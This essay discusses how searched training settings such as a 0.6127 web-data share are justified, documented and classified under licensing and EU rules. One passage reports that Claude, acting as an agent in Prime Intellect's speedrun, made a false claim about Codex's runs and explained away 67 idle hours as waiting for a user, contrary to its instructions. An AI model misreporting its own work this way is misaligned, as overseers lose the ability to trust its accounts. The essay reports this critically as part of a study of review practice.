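A skeptical reader can always avoid the trap by accepting *p* only if the results support it and the demon couldn't have produced results for the opposite. The demon can then get the reader to accept *p* only if results for the opposite are out of its reach. It would need those results to get the reader to accept the opposite, so it can't have the power to do both.

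Nobody can usually work out everything the demon might have done, so Cooper and colleagues offer a practical version for random search. A team runs K·R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and accepts a claim only if every group supports it. Suppose no value is more than e^γ times as likely under one permitted search distribution as under another. The team is then safe if

R ≥ √(t·e^(γK)/K)

If a demon has time for 10,000 trials, the team runs its trials in groups of 10, and γ = 0.1 (so the permitted distributions differ by at most about 11%), the team needs 53 groups, or 530 trials, to defend itself. If γ is 1, it needs about 47,000 trials, which is more than the demon has time to run.

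The guarantee is therefore practical only when everyone already nearly agrees on the range to search. It doesn't cover the Adam mistake, because a search that never tries a large ε and one that does are infinitely far apart by this measure.

For that problem, Cooper and colleagues recommend widening the range until performance starts to get worse, and stating how the range was chosen. This is probably the most useful advice in the paper.

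They also tried a looser form of their defense on the optimizers, with 200 runs of each. In 79% of 10,000 random resamplings, the results supported the conclusion that gradient descent is no better than Adam. A reader who required 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, but one who required 80% would draw no conclusion, so the required level of agreement is also a setting that somebody has to choose and report.

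### What do developers publish?

Each Olmix swarm comes with three files. One lists the data shares for every proxy, another lists the scores, and the third gives the natural shares and the number of tokens available in each domain. These files are the inputs to the public Olmix program, so a reviewer can recompute a mixture without training any models. The reviewer could double the penalty, leave out the coding tasks or discard half the runs, and see how much each share changes. Six of the searches have three seeds each, so the reviewer can also check how much the result depends on chance.

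Chen and colleagues compared mixture reuse with a full search after every data update, but the release includes only one full search from this comparison, with 512 runs over the final 64 domains. A reader can't tell from the files whether the team ran the other full searches or only calculated how much compute they would need. The dataset card also doesn't identify any swarm as the source of Olmo 3's final shares.

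Olmo 3 has a broad public record in other respects. Ettinger and colleagues released the training text and the 9 trillion tokens of source text they selected it from, along with the code, the intermediate versions of the model and the training logs. A reviewer can check a data share in the settings file by counting the tokens in the training text.

Marin, an open AI lab, keeps a less uniform record that contains more reasons. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the weights, code, data recipes and experimental detours are all public. Marin opens a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for each experiment, where people can discuss it. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of these pages to the run logs and a short conclusion. For the learning-rate schedule, the conclusion is: "Cosine is best. High LR is important. WSD isn't terrible." (LR is the learning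 rate, and WSD is a schedule that holds the rate steady before lowering it at the end.)

The list includes failures, such as three attempts to improve the last phase of training with reformatted text, none of which helped much. It also shows when a reason was weak. Marin adopted z-loss, a penalty that stops a model's output scores from growing too large, because it "seems not harmful". A separate experiment gives a better reason: z-loss helped when those scores exploded late in training. A reviewer who saw only the setting would not know either reason. But people curate the list by hand, and it leaves out experiments without a run or report.

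Marin has also published a prediction before a run. In Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights. The forecast was too cautious, since the finished model had a lower loss, but publishing it in advance lets everyone measure the error.

Marin and Olmo are unusual in letting outsiders examine the search behind a model's data mixture. Open-weight developers such as Alibaba let outsiders test the finished model but not examine that search. Anthropic and OpenAI keep even the weights of their leading models private. For those models, a reviewer would need access from the company or a legal right to ask for the record.

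### What do European rules require?

Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". They must also describe what the model is designed to optimize for and, where applicable, the relevance of its different parameters. "Parameters" is ambiguous here because engineers use the word for both a model's weights and settings.

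"It scored best" would probably not satisfy this wording on its own. It is a rationale of sorts but leaves out the assumptions, such as that data mixtures rank in the same order on small models as on large ones. A company could add them in a sentence or two. It could also argue that the key choice was to use a proxy search, and that a web share of 0.6127 is too small a detail to need its own rationale. The clause doesn't mention search ranges, losing candidates or run logs.

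To help companies comply, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form. The Decoder reports that the form covers details including a model's design, training methods and data sources, and that companies must provide the documentation on request to the EU's AI Office and to downstream providers (businesses that build the model into their own products).

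The AI Office and downstream providers may receive different answers. The law has a separate list for downstream providers, the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which begins with practical matters such as the model's intended tasks and the systems it can be part of. An independent researcher may never see the reasons a company gives the AI Office, because documents provided on request aren't necessarily published.

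### A minimum record

Cooper and colleagues define a complete log as everything needed to reproduce a search, including its code, seeds, inputs, results and running time. Teams should keep that much if they can. A reviewer who has to decide whether to trust one number can start with a much shorter record:

| Item | What the team writes down | What a reviewer can test |
|---|---|---|
| Range searched | The limits for each setting and how the program drew candidates | Whether the winner is at an edge, and whether obvious alternatives had a chance |
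| Scoring rule | The tasks or text used, and how much each counts | Whether another reasonable weighting gives a different value |
| Budget | The number and length of runs, for the winner and its rivals | Whether the winner simply had more tries |
| Proxy size | The weights, including how the team counted them, the training tokens and the learning rate | Whether the ranking holds for a larger or better-tuned model |
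| Seeds | The seeds for each candidate and the spread of scores | Whether the winner's lead is larger than chance |
| Runners-up | The values and scores of close rivals and of some clearly worse candidates | How many other values would have worked as well |
| Code version | The exact versions of the search code, data and tokenizer | Whether the program matches its description, and whether the value is out of date |

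A reviewer also needs the code version. Chen and colleagues had to use RegMix's public code to find out how large its proxy models really were.

For the web share in the sample settings file, an invented record might look like this:

```
web: 0.6127
  range:      0.30 to 0.90, other shares rescaled
  score:      average loss on 20 tasks, equal weight
  budget:     18 proxies, then 5 mixtures retested
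  proxy:      30M weights, 3B tokens, learning rate 0.001
  seeds:      3 per retested mixture, spread 0.003
  runners_up: 0.58 (+0.001), 0.66 (+0.001),
              0.45 (+0.012), 0.80 (+0.009)
  code:       search v1.4, data v7, tokenizer v2
```

The numbers in brackets show how much worse each runner-up's loss was. A reviewer can see that 0.58 and 0.66 did as well as 0.6127, given the spread between seeds, and that 0.45 and 0.80 did clearly worse. The winner isn't near an edge of the range. The record also shows a weakness in the search, which is that the team trained every proxy at a single learning rate. The reviewer could ask for a repeat at a much lower rate, the remedy Wang and colleagues recommend.

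A team could still run five searches, hide four and fill in this record for the fifth, just as Cooper and colleagues' demon deletes unwelcome results. Writing down the range, scoring rule and budget before the search makes that harder, especially if a program logs every run.

Even a complete and accurate record shows only how the search selected a web share of 0.6127, not why that share works. A reviewer can see from it that lowering the share to 0.45 raised the loss by 0.012, but not what the model failed to learn with less web text. To find that out, somebody would have to compare the two models' mistakes or run new experiments on what the web pages contribute.

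## Do searched settings count as code?

A colleague normally reads a code change before the team accepts it, but teams test new model weights instead, because nobody can read billions of them. If the change sets the share of web text in the training data to 0.6127, it isn't obvious whether the team should review it by reading or by testing. People could reasonably treat searched settings as code, as learned artifacts, or as a third category with its own kind of review.

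### The case for calling them code

The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free-software license, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025) repeats this wording. The definition does not depend on who wrote the code or why. An engineer who wants a different web share opens the settings file, changes the number and starts the run. The training program reads the number at a known place, and anyone can compare the old value with the new one or restore the old one.

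On this view, the missing reason doesn't matter. Linux developers had this argument long before anyone searched for data mixtures. Many hardware drivers contain tables of unexplained numbers, which they load into a device's registers (small storage cells that control how it works). A contributor to *more evil firmwares found*, a thread on a Debian mailing list, wrote that engineers often work out such values by hand and type them in, with no script to generate them. Richter argued on the Linux kernel's mailing list that when a driver sets only a few values, the preferred form may well be the numbers themselves, even if people need documentation to change them effectively. In a later discussion, somebody asked where the numbers in such a table came from. Finney (2009) replied in *Linux-libre for Debian Lenny* that this was a request for documentation, which plenty of source code lacks.

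Oliva (2021) defends the same position in *Potential nonfree code in Linux-libre*. Linux-libre is a version of the Linux kernel without its non-free parts. Oliva argues that code with uninformative names and incomprehensible constants is still source code if its developers wrote it that way, and that a reader who finds it inconvenient can't infer that a more convenient version ever existed.

AI agents that edit training scripts strengthen the case. According to Garry's List, the agent in one early run of Karpathy's autoresearch tried 83 changes and kept 15. It raised one learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and changed which layers of the model process only nearby text. Both were edits to the same file of about 630 lines, and a reviewer would gain little by sorting them into code and settings. Karpathy has said that once an agent can modify the code arbitrarily, the notion of a hyperparameter "dissolves".

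The comparison with hardware tables is imperfect because a searched setting usually did have a better-documented form, at least for a while, in the search program that somebody wrote and ran. Oliva argues that nobody should assume such a form exists.

### The case for calling them learned artifacts

The search for a data mixture, as described earlier, is one optimization inside another. The same is true of any searched setting. If *w* is the model's weights and λ is a setting, then

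w(λ) = argmin over w of L_train(w, λ)  
λ* = argmin over λ of L_val(w(λ))

The inner line fits the weights to the training data, and the outer line fits the setting to the validation data. The inner line follows gradients and the outer one usually compares whole runs, but both return whatever values make a loss small.

A model with a single weight shows how much of the data can end up in a setting. Suppose the training measurements average 2.0, and the developers use a weight-decay penalty of strength λ. Training minimizes

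(w − 2.0)² + λ·w²

which gives w = 2.0/(1 + λ). The developers then search for the λ that works best on validation measurements, which average 1.6. The best weight for those is 1.6, so the search returns λ = 0.25. With a validation average of 1.8 it would have returned 0.11. Nobody designed the 0.25, and anyone who knows it and the training average can calculate the validation average. The setting was fitted to data just as the weight was.

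Values learned in one program can also be settings in another. DoReMi's 22 domain weights change during the proxy model's training, alongside the proxy's own weights, but the large model's training program reads their averages as fixed settings.

Settings fitted to data can be overfitted, which means they suit the accidents of one test and fail on another. In an early autoresearch run, the changes the agent kept included a new random seed (137 instead of 42) and a warmup lasting 5% of training. Neither helped in a later session. A person reading the script would have had no reason to object to 137, since any seed is acceptable, but if they had thought of it as a fitted value, they would have asked for a test on fresh data, as people routinely do with a trained model.

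I think this argument is right about where the numbers come from, but it is too broad, because it also applies to ordinary code written by an agent. The agent keeps a line of code because the score improved, so that line is fitted to the validation data too. If reviewers therefore only tested the result, they would stop reading code that people can still understand.

### The case for a third kind

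A searched setting is written like code but produced like a learned artifact, so a reviewer could treat it as neither. Laboratories treat calibration constants this way. A technician can read a constant in an instrument's menu and change it, but trusts it because of a certificate that lists the reference standard, the date and the measurement error. The search record would give a reviewer similar grounds for trusting a searched setting.

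Under this position, the team needs only the minimum record described earlier, including the range, the scoring rule and the runners-up. It doesn't need a theory of why 0.6127 works. The record lets someone judge whether 0.6127 beat 0.58 by more than chance, which they couldn't learn by reading the file or testing the finished model.

It is hard to decide which settings need a record, because a value doesn't show how it was chosen. An engineer who tries four learning rates and keeps the best one has also run a search, though a small and unlogged one. A rule that applied only to automated searches would allow that engineer's value but block a better-tested one.

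### Is the preferred form the number or the search?

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), which many people use to decide whether software is open source, has a test similar to the GPL's. It requires source code to be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". It also rules out intermediate forms, such as the output of a preprocessor, a program that expands shorthand in the source before a compiler translates it.

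The ban on preprocessor output as source code doesn't seem to cover a searched number, such as the share of web text in a data mixture. Both are outputs of programs, but preprocessor output is harder to edit than the original code, while the number is still easy to change. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says the rule is meant to make modification easy so that programs can evolve. It adds that being able to read source isn't enough for independent peer review, because people also need to experiment with changes.

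How developers change a searched setting is a better guide to whether it counts as code. Sometimes they edit the value by hand, and sometimes they run a new search. Karpathy lowered nanochat's ratio of data to weights from 9.5 to 8.7 by editing the number. The Olmo 3 team fixed a split of 75% web text and 25% code by hand for one of its searches, but when new data arrived, it searched again for the shares affected. Another group, whose tokenizer didn't match DoReMi's, used weights from a new search because nobody could have worked out by hand how to adjust 22 shares for a smaller vocabulary.

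The preferred form depends on the modification. Someone who wants slightly more code in the mixture needs only the number, but adding a data source, changing the tokenizer or optimizing for different tasks requires the search. A developer who publishes the number but not the search has released the preferred form only for the first kind of change.

Oliva gives the example of Linux-libre's developers, who once believed that certain configuration files for plug-in PC cards contained non-free software. They later learned that the files were a compact encoding of settings, which programs could convert to readable text and back without losing anything. No program can similarly recover the search that produced 0.6127, because many different searches could have ended at that number.

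### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the project began because nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for modifying an AI system was. The definition's answer has three parts, and a web share of 0.6127 could belong to any of them:

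| Part of the definition | Wording that could cover the web share | How developers must release it |
|---|---|---|
| Data Information | How the data was "obtained and selected" | Under approved terms |
| Code | "arguments and settings used" in training | Under an approved open-source license |
| Parameters | "weights or other configuration settings" | Under approved terms |

The definition doesn't say so, but the most sensible reading is probably that settings which control training belong with the code, while settings needed to run the finished model, such as its number of layers, belong with the weights. The choice has some legal effect because the definition requires an ordinary license for code but "terms" for parameters. The FAQ explains that the definition uses "terms" because it isn't yet clear what legal mechanism would keep parameters free.

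The Code section also requires "hyperparameters search code", if the developers used any. That goes well beyond the old rule for software, which doesn't require an open-source compiler. According to the FAQ, the rules differ because compilers are standardized and training code isn't, so nobody can modify a model properly without the developers' own training code. The same reasoning applies to search programs. RegMix and Olmix both fit a regression to a swarm of proxy models, but a team that swapped one for the other would get different data shares.

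The definition doesn't explicitly require developers to release the results of the search. A developer could publish the final number and the search program, delete all 512 proxy runs, and still meet the wording. A reader who wanted to know how close 0.58 came to being chosen would have to rerun the search. The Parameters section comes closer to covering this kind of history, since it suggests releasing checkpoints from key intermediate stages of training. A reviewer might therefore get more information if searched settings counted as parameters rather than code.

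The double listing looks more like loose drafting than a decision. According to the Open Source Initiative's report on the process, volunteers split into groups in early 2024 to study Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, and voted on which components people would need to use, study, modify and share them. The vote classed training code as required, and research papers and usage documentation as "maybe required". The published tally has no separate line for training settings or for the search behind them. Documentation ranked low, much as Finney would have wanted, so the reasons for a setting were unlikely to become a requirement.

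Volunteers, including many from those groups, then checked 13 systems against drafts of the definition. Most couldn't finish because they couldn't find the necessary documents online.

Debian, which maintains a large free operating system, considered a stricter rule in its *General Resolution* (2025). The rule would have rejected AI models that came without their original training data or training program, but its proposer withdrew it. Even under that rule, people could have disagreed about whether the training program includes the search that chose its settings.

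### Were hand-set values ever better justified?

Anyone who wants extra review for searched settings has to explain why settings chosen by hand need less. The computer scientist Ben Recht has written that "hyperparameters are just vibes", meaning that people mostly choose them by feel. He counts everything in a neural network except the trained weights as a hyperparameter, including the number of layers, the Adam constants, the random seed and even the bugs in the code.

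In the talk *Are hyperparameters vibes?*, Formánek (2025), a researcher at a German supercomputing center, asks whether a search can do better. He defines a hyperparameter as any explicit or implicit choice that someone has to make before running an algorithm. A grid search compares many values instead of requiring someone to choose one. But there are too many combinations to try them all, so someone has to restrict the range, and the range is a new setting that needs a reason. A second search could choose the range, but it would have settings too.

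Formánek compares this with the Münchhausen trilemma, the philosopher Hans Albert's argument about all justification. If every reason needs another reason, the chain either goes on forever, returns to something it was meant to support, or stops at a claim that people simply accept. For the web share, the chain might run from 0.6127 to the proxy scores, then to the 20 tasks that produced them, and then to someone's judgment that those were the right tasks.

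The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no search method beats another when averaged over every possible problem, so a method's use can't be defended by saying it is best for every problem. Formánek illustrates the theorem with a single setting that can be 1, 2 or 3, where each value scores either 0 or 1, giving eight possible ways to assign the scores. A search that tries the values in the order 1, 2, 3 finds a 1 on its first trial in four of the eight cases, and within two trials in six. A search in the order 3, 2, 1 does equally well, as does one that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next.

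Real problems are not an even sample of all possible problems. For example, learning rates of 0.0010 and 0.0011 nearly always give similar results, and most search methods rely on that. Formánek accepts that such assumptions are the usual solution, but asks how anyone justifies them. Researchers keep the algorithms that seem to work and drop the rest. He thinks no one can show that this process leads to the best choices, and concludes that hyperparameters are indeed vibes.

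The argument succeeds against anyone who says that 0.6127 is the best possible share, but a reviewer rarely needs to know whether it is. It is more useful to test whether the value would change if the team had made a different choice one level up. If a wider range, another seed and a slightly different set of tasks all lead to shares between 0.58 and 0.66, the team's unexplained choice of range did little harm, and the chain of choices can end there. If the result moves a lot, as it did when Cooper and colleagues let Adam's ε grow very large, the team knows which choice needs a better reason.

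The trilemma also applies to every other kind of knowledge, including the belief that a line of ordinary code is correct, so it can't be a reason to trust hand-set values more or less than searched ones.

Hand-set values often do worse than searched ones. Karpathy had carefully tuned his training program by hand before he ran an agent on it. The agent still found that he had set the Adam constants badly and had never tuned the weight-decay schedule. A value that beat 50 recorded alternatives has more evidence behind it than one an expert chose because it usually works. This suggests that a record is worth keeping for any setting that matters, whether a person or a program chose it.

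### Can a reviewer question the chooser?

Defenders of hand-set values reply that a reviewer can at least ask the person who chose them. A good answer is more informative than a log. For example, a reviewer can read Karpathy's short note on why he stopped at 8.7 and learn what would have changed his mind.

In practice, the person who could explain a setting is often unavailable. On most teams nobody chose 0.9 for β₁, because it was the library's default. People who did choose a setting leave or forget their reasons. Many of the political science papers mentioned earlier didn't report their tuning, and a reader who wrote to those researchers years later might not learn much. People can also sincerely give a reason that wasn't the real one or that is wrong.

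A reviewer can question an AI agent too, as Prime Intellect did repeatedly during its speedrun, with mixed results. When the company challenged Claude's false claim about Codex's repeat runs, Claude checked again and explained its mistake about as well as a human would have. When the company asked Claude to write about its own idle time, the answer was much less useful. Claude rejected the reading that it had wasted 67 hours of compute and said it had been waiting for the user, although its instructions were to keep going without one.

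In both cases Prime Intellect could judge the answer only because it had the logs. The company also used the logs to trace three components of the recipes back to where each idea first appeared in the agent's reading. Claude had stopped working before it found one of them, Contra-Muon. It found the idea only after people restarted it, because the restart made it download the latest public contributions. Contra-Muon is therefore in the recipe partly because of an interruption that had nothing to do with its merits, which an agent describing its own design choices could easily have left out.

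Nobody can question a random search, but a reviewer with files like Olmix's can recompute the shares without, say, the coding tasks. An engineer who chose the shares by hand could only guess how leaving those tasks out would change them. Being able to question the person who chose a setting therefore helps when that person remembers and something else can confirm the answer, but reviewers can also get answers about some searched settings by recomputing them.

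### Five tests

The three positions disagree partly because each relies on a different feature of a setting. Supporters of the code view look at the setting's role in the program and how easy it is to edit. Those who call it a learned artifact look at whether anyone knows a reason for the value. For a reviewer, it also matters whether people can predict the effect of a change and how many numbers there are.

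Here is how six examples do on these tests. The last two are a list of weights, one for each of 100 million training documents, and a quality classifier, which is a small model that scores documents so that the training program can drop the worst.

| Example | Role in the program | Ease of editing | Foreseeable effect | Known reason | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set batch size | Sets how much text goes into each update | Change one number | Mostly | Usually a partial one | 1 number |
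| Searched schedule | Sets the learning rate at each step | Change a few linked numbers | Exact for the rate, rough for the loss | For warmup and decay, not the exact curve | About 7 numbers |
| 22 domain weights | Set how often to draw from each domain | Easy, but raising one share lowers others | Exact for the text, rough for the model | For a few shares at most | 22 numbers |
| Agent-tuned constant | Varies, often one step of the update rule | Change one number | Often unclear | The agent's note, if there is one | 1 number |
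| One weight per document | Set how often to draw each document | Only with another program | Tiny for one weight, unclear for all of them | Only the rule or search that produced them | 100 million numbers |
| Trained quality classifier | Decides which documents to keep | Only by retraining | Testable on sample documents | In the examples it learned from | Often millions of numbers |

The batch size looks like code by nearly every test. The gradient's random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so going from 256 sequences to 512 cuts it by about 29%. Engineers also know that a large batch may not fit in memory. But the effect of changing the batch size depends on other lines in the settings file. The sample file fixes the number of steps, so doubling the batch would also double the amount of training text, from about 210 billion tokens to 420 billion.

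An agent-tuned constant, like the batch size, is a single number that anyone can change in a second. Prime Intellect's floor of 0.3825 differs from the batch size only in that nobody has published a reason for it and few people could guess what 0.39 would do. A test that looks only at the file would classify the two the same way. Some agent-tuned constants do come with a good reason. In the autoresearch run, the agent halved the batch size from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000 with the note "more steps". Each trial lasted five minutes, so smaller batches let the model make more updates in that time. A reviewer can check that reason and see that it might not hold for a run without a time limit.

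Domain weights and document weights do the same thing but differ in number. Giving every document in a domain the same weight produces domain weights, and splitting the domains into ever smaller groups eventually gives one weight per document. There is no obvious point along the way at which settings become a learned artifact. However, the 22 domain shares hold at most 214 bits of information, while 100 million document weights with four decimal places could hold about 1.3 billion.

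Linux-libre's developers face a similar problem. Their checking script, *deblob-check*, searches source files for "too-long undocumented sequences of numbers", which often turn out to be disguised programs. A long table can pass if it is explained, and a short one can pass without an explanation. This rule would work well for document weights, but it would never flag a single constant like 0.3825, however much that constant changed the model.

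The modification test is clearest for document weights. If the team got them by running the quality classifier on every document and recording the scores, a developer who wanted different weights would change the classifier and run it again. The list of weights is therefore an intermediate form, like a preprocessor's output. This holds even if the classifier contains fewer numbers than the list, so the larger of the two isn't always the one that needs deeper review.

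The classifier's effect is easier to foresee than its place in the table might suggest. A reviewer can give it a page of medical text or a forum post and immediately see whether it keeps the text. They can also read the examples of good and bad documents it learned from. Testing a web share takes longer because someone has to train a model first. In both cases, finding the effect on the finished model requires a training run.

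### What would each classification ask of a reviewer?

Suppose a team proposes to raise the web share from 0.55 to 0.6127 and reduce the other shares to match. If this counts as code, the reviewer checks that the shares still sum to one, finds where the data loader uses them, and makes sure the web collection has enough text to avoid heavy repetition. This review might take half an hour and would catch a misplaced decimal point, but it would miss that someone had found the share with a different tokenizer unless a comment mentioned the difference.

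If the share counts as a learned artifact, the reviewer tests its effects. They would train models with each share, using several seeds, and compare the results on text not used in the search, both on average and for individual subjects. With two shares and three seeds, that means training six models of 1 billion weights each. Of the three kinds of review, only this one could reveal a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found. But it is far too much work to do for every line in a settings file, and it isn't warranted for a batch size that someone changed to fit a new chip.

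If the share is a readable setting that needs a record, the reviewer does the half-hour check and then reads the record of the search. They look for close runners-up, a winning value at the edge of the range searched, and any change to the data or tokenizer since the search. They ask for new training runs only when the record leaves a doubt that matters. This approach is weak because it depends on an honest and complete record, which an outsider usually can't confirm.

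The other examples need different combinations of these checks. For document weights, a reviewer would do best to ignore most of the list and examine the program that produced it, along with a sample of the documents with the highest and lowest weights. For the classifier, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading its weights, so they would look at pages just above and below the cut-off and measure which subjects lose the most text.

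The most useful check on an agent-tuned constant may be to remove it. Prime Intellect's removal tests made up only about 5% of its runs. A reviewer who doesn't understand the constant can still ask the team to run this test by resetting it to its default, retraining with a few seeds, and checking whether anything gets worse. If nothing does, the team can delete the line instead of explaining it.
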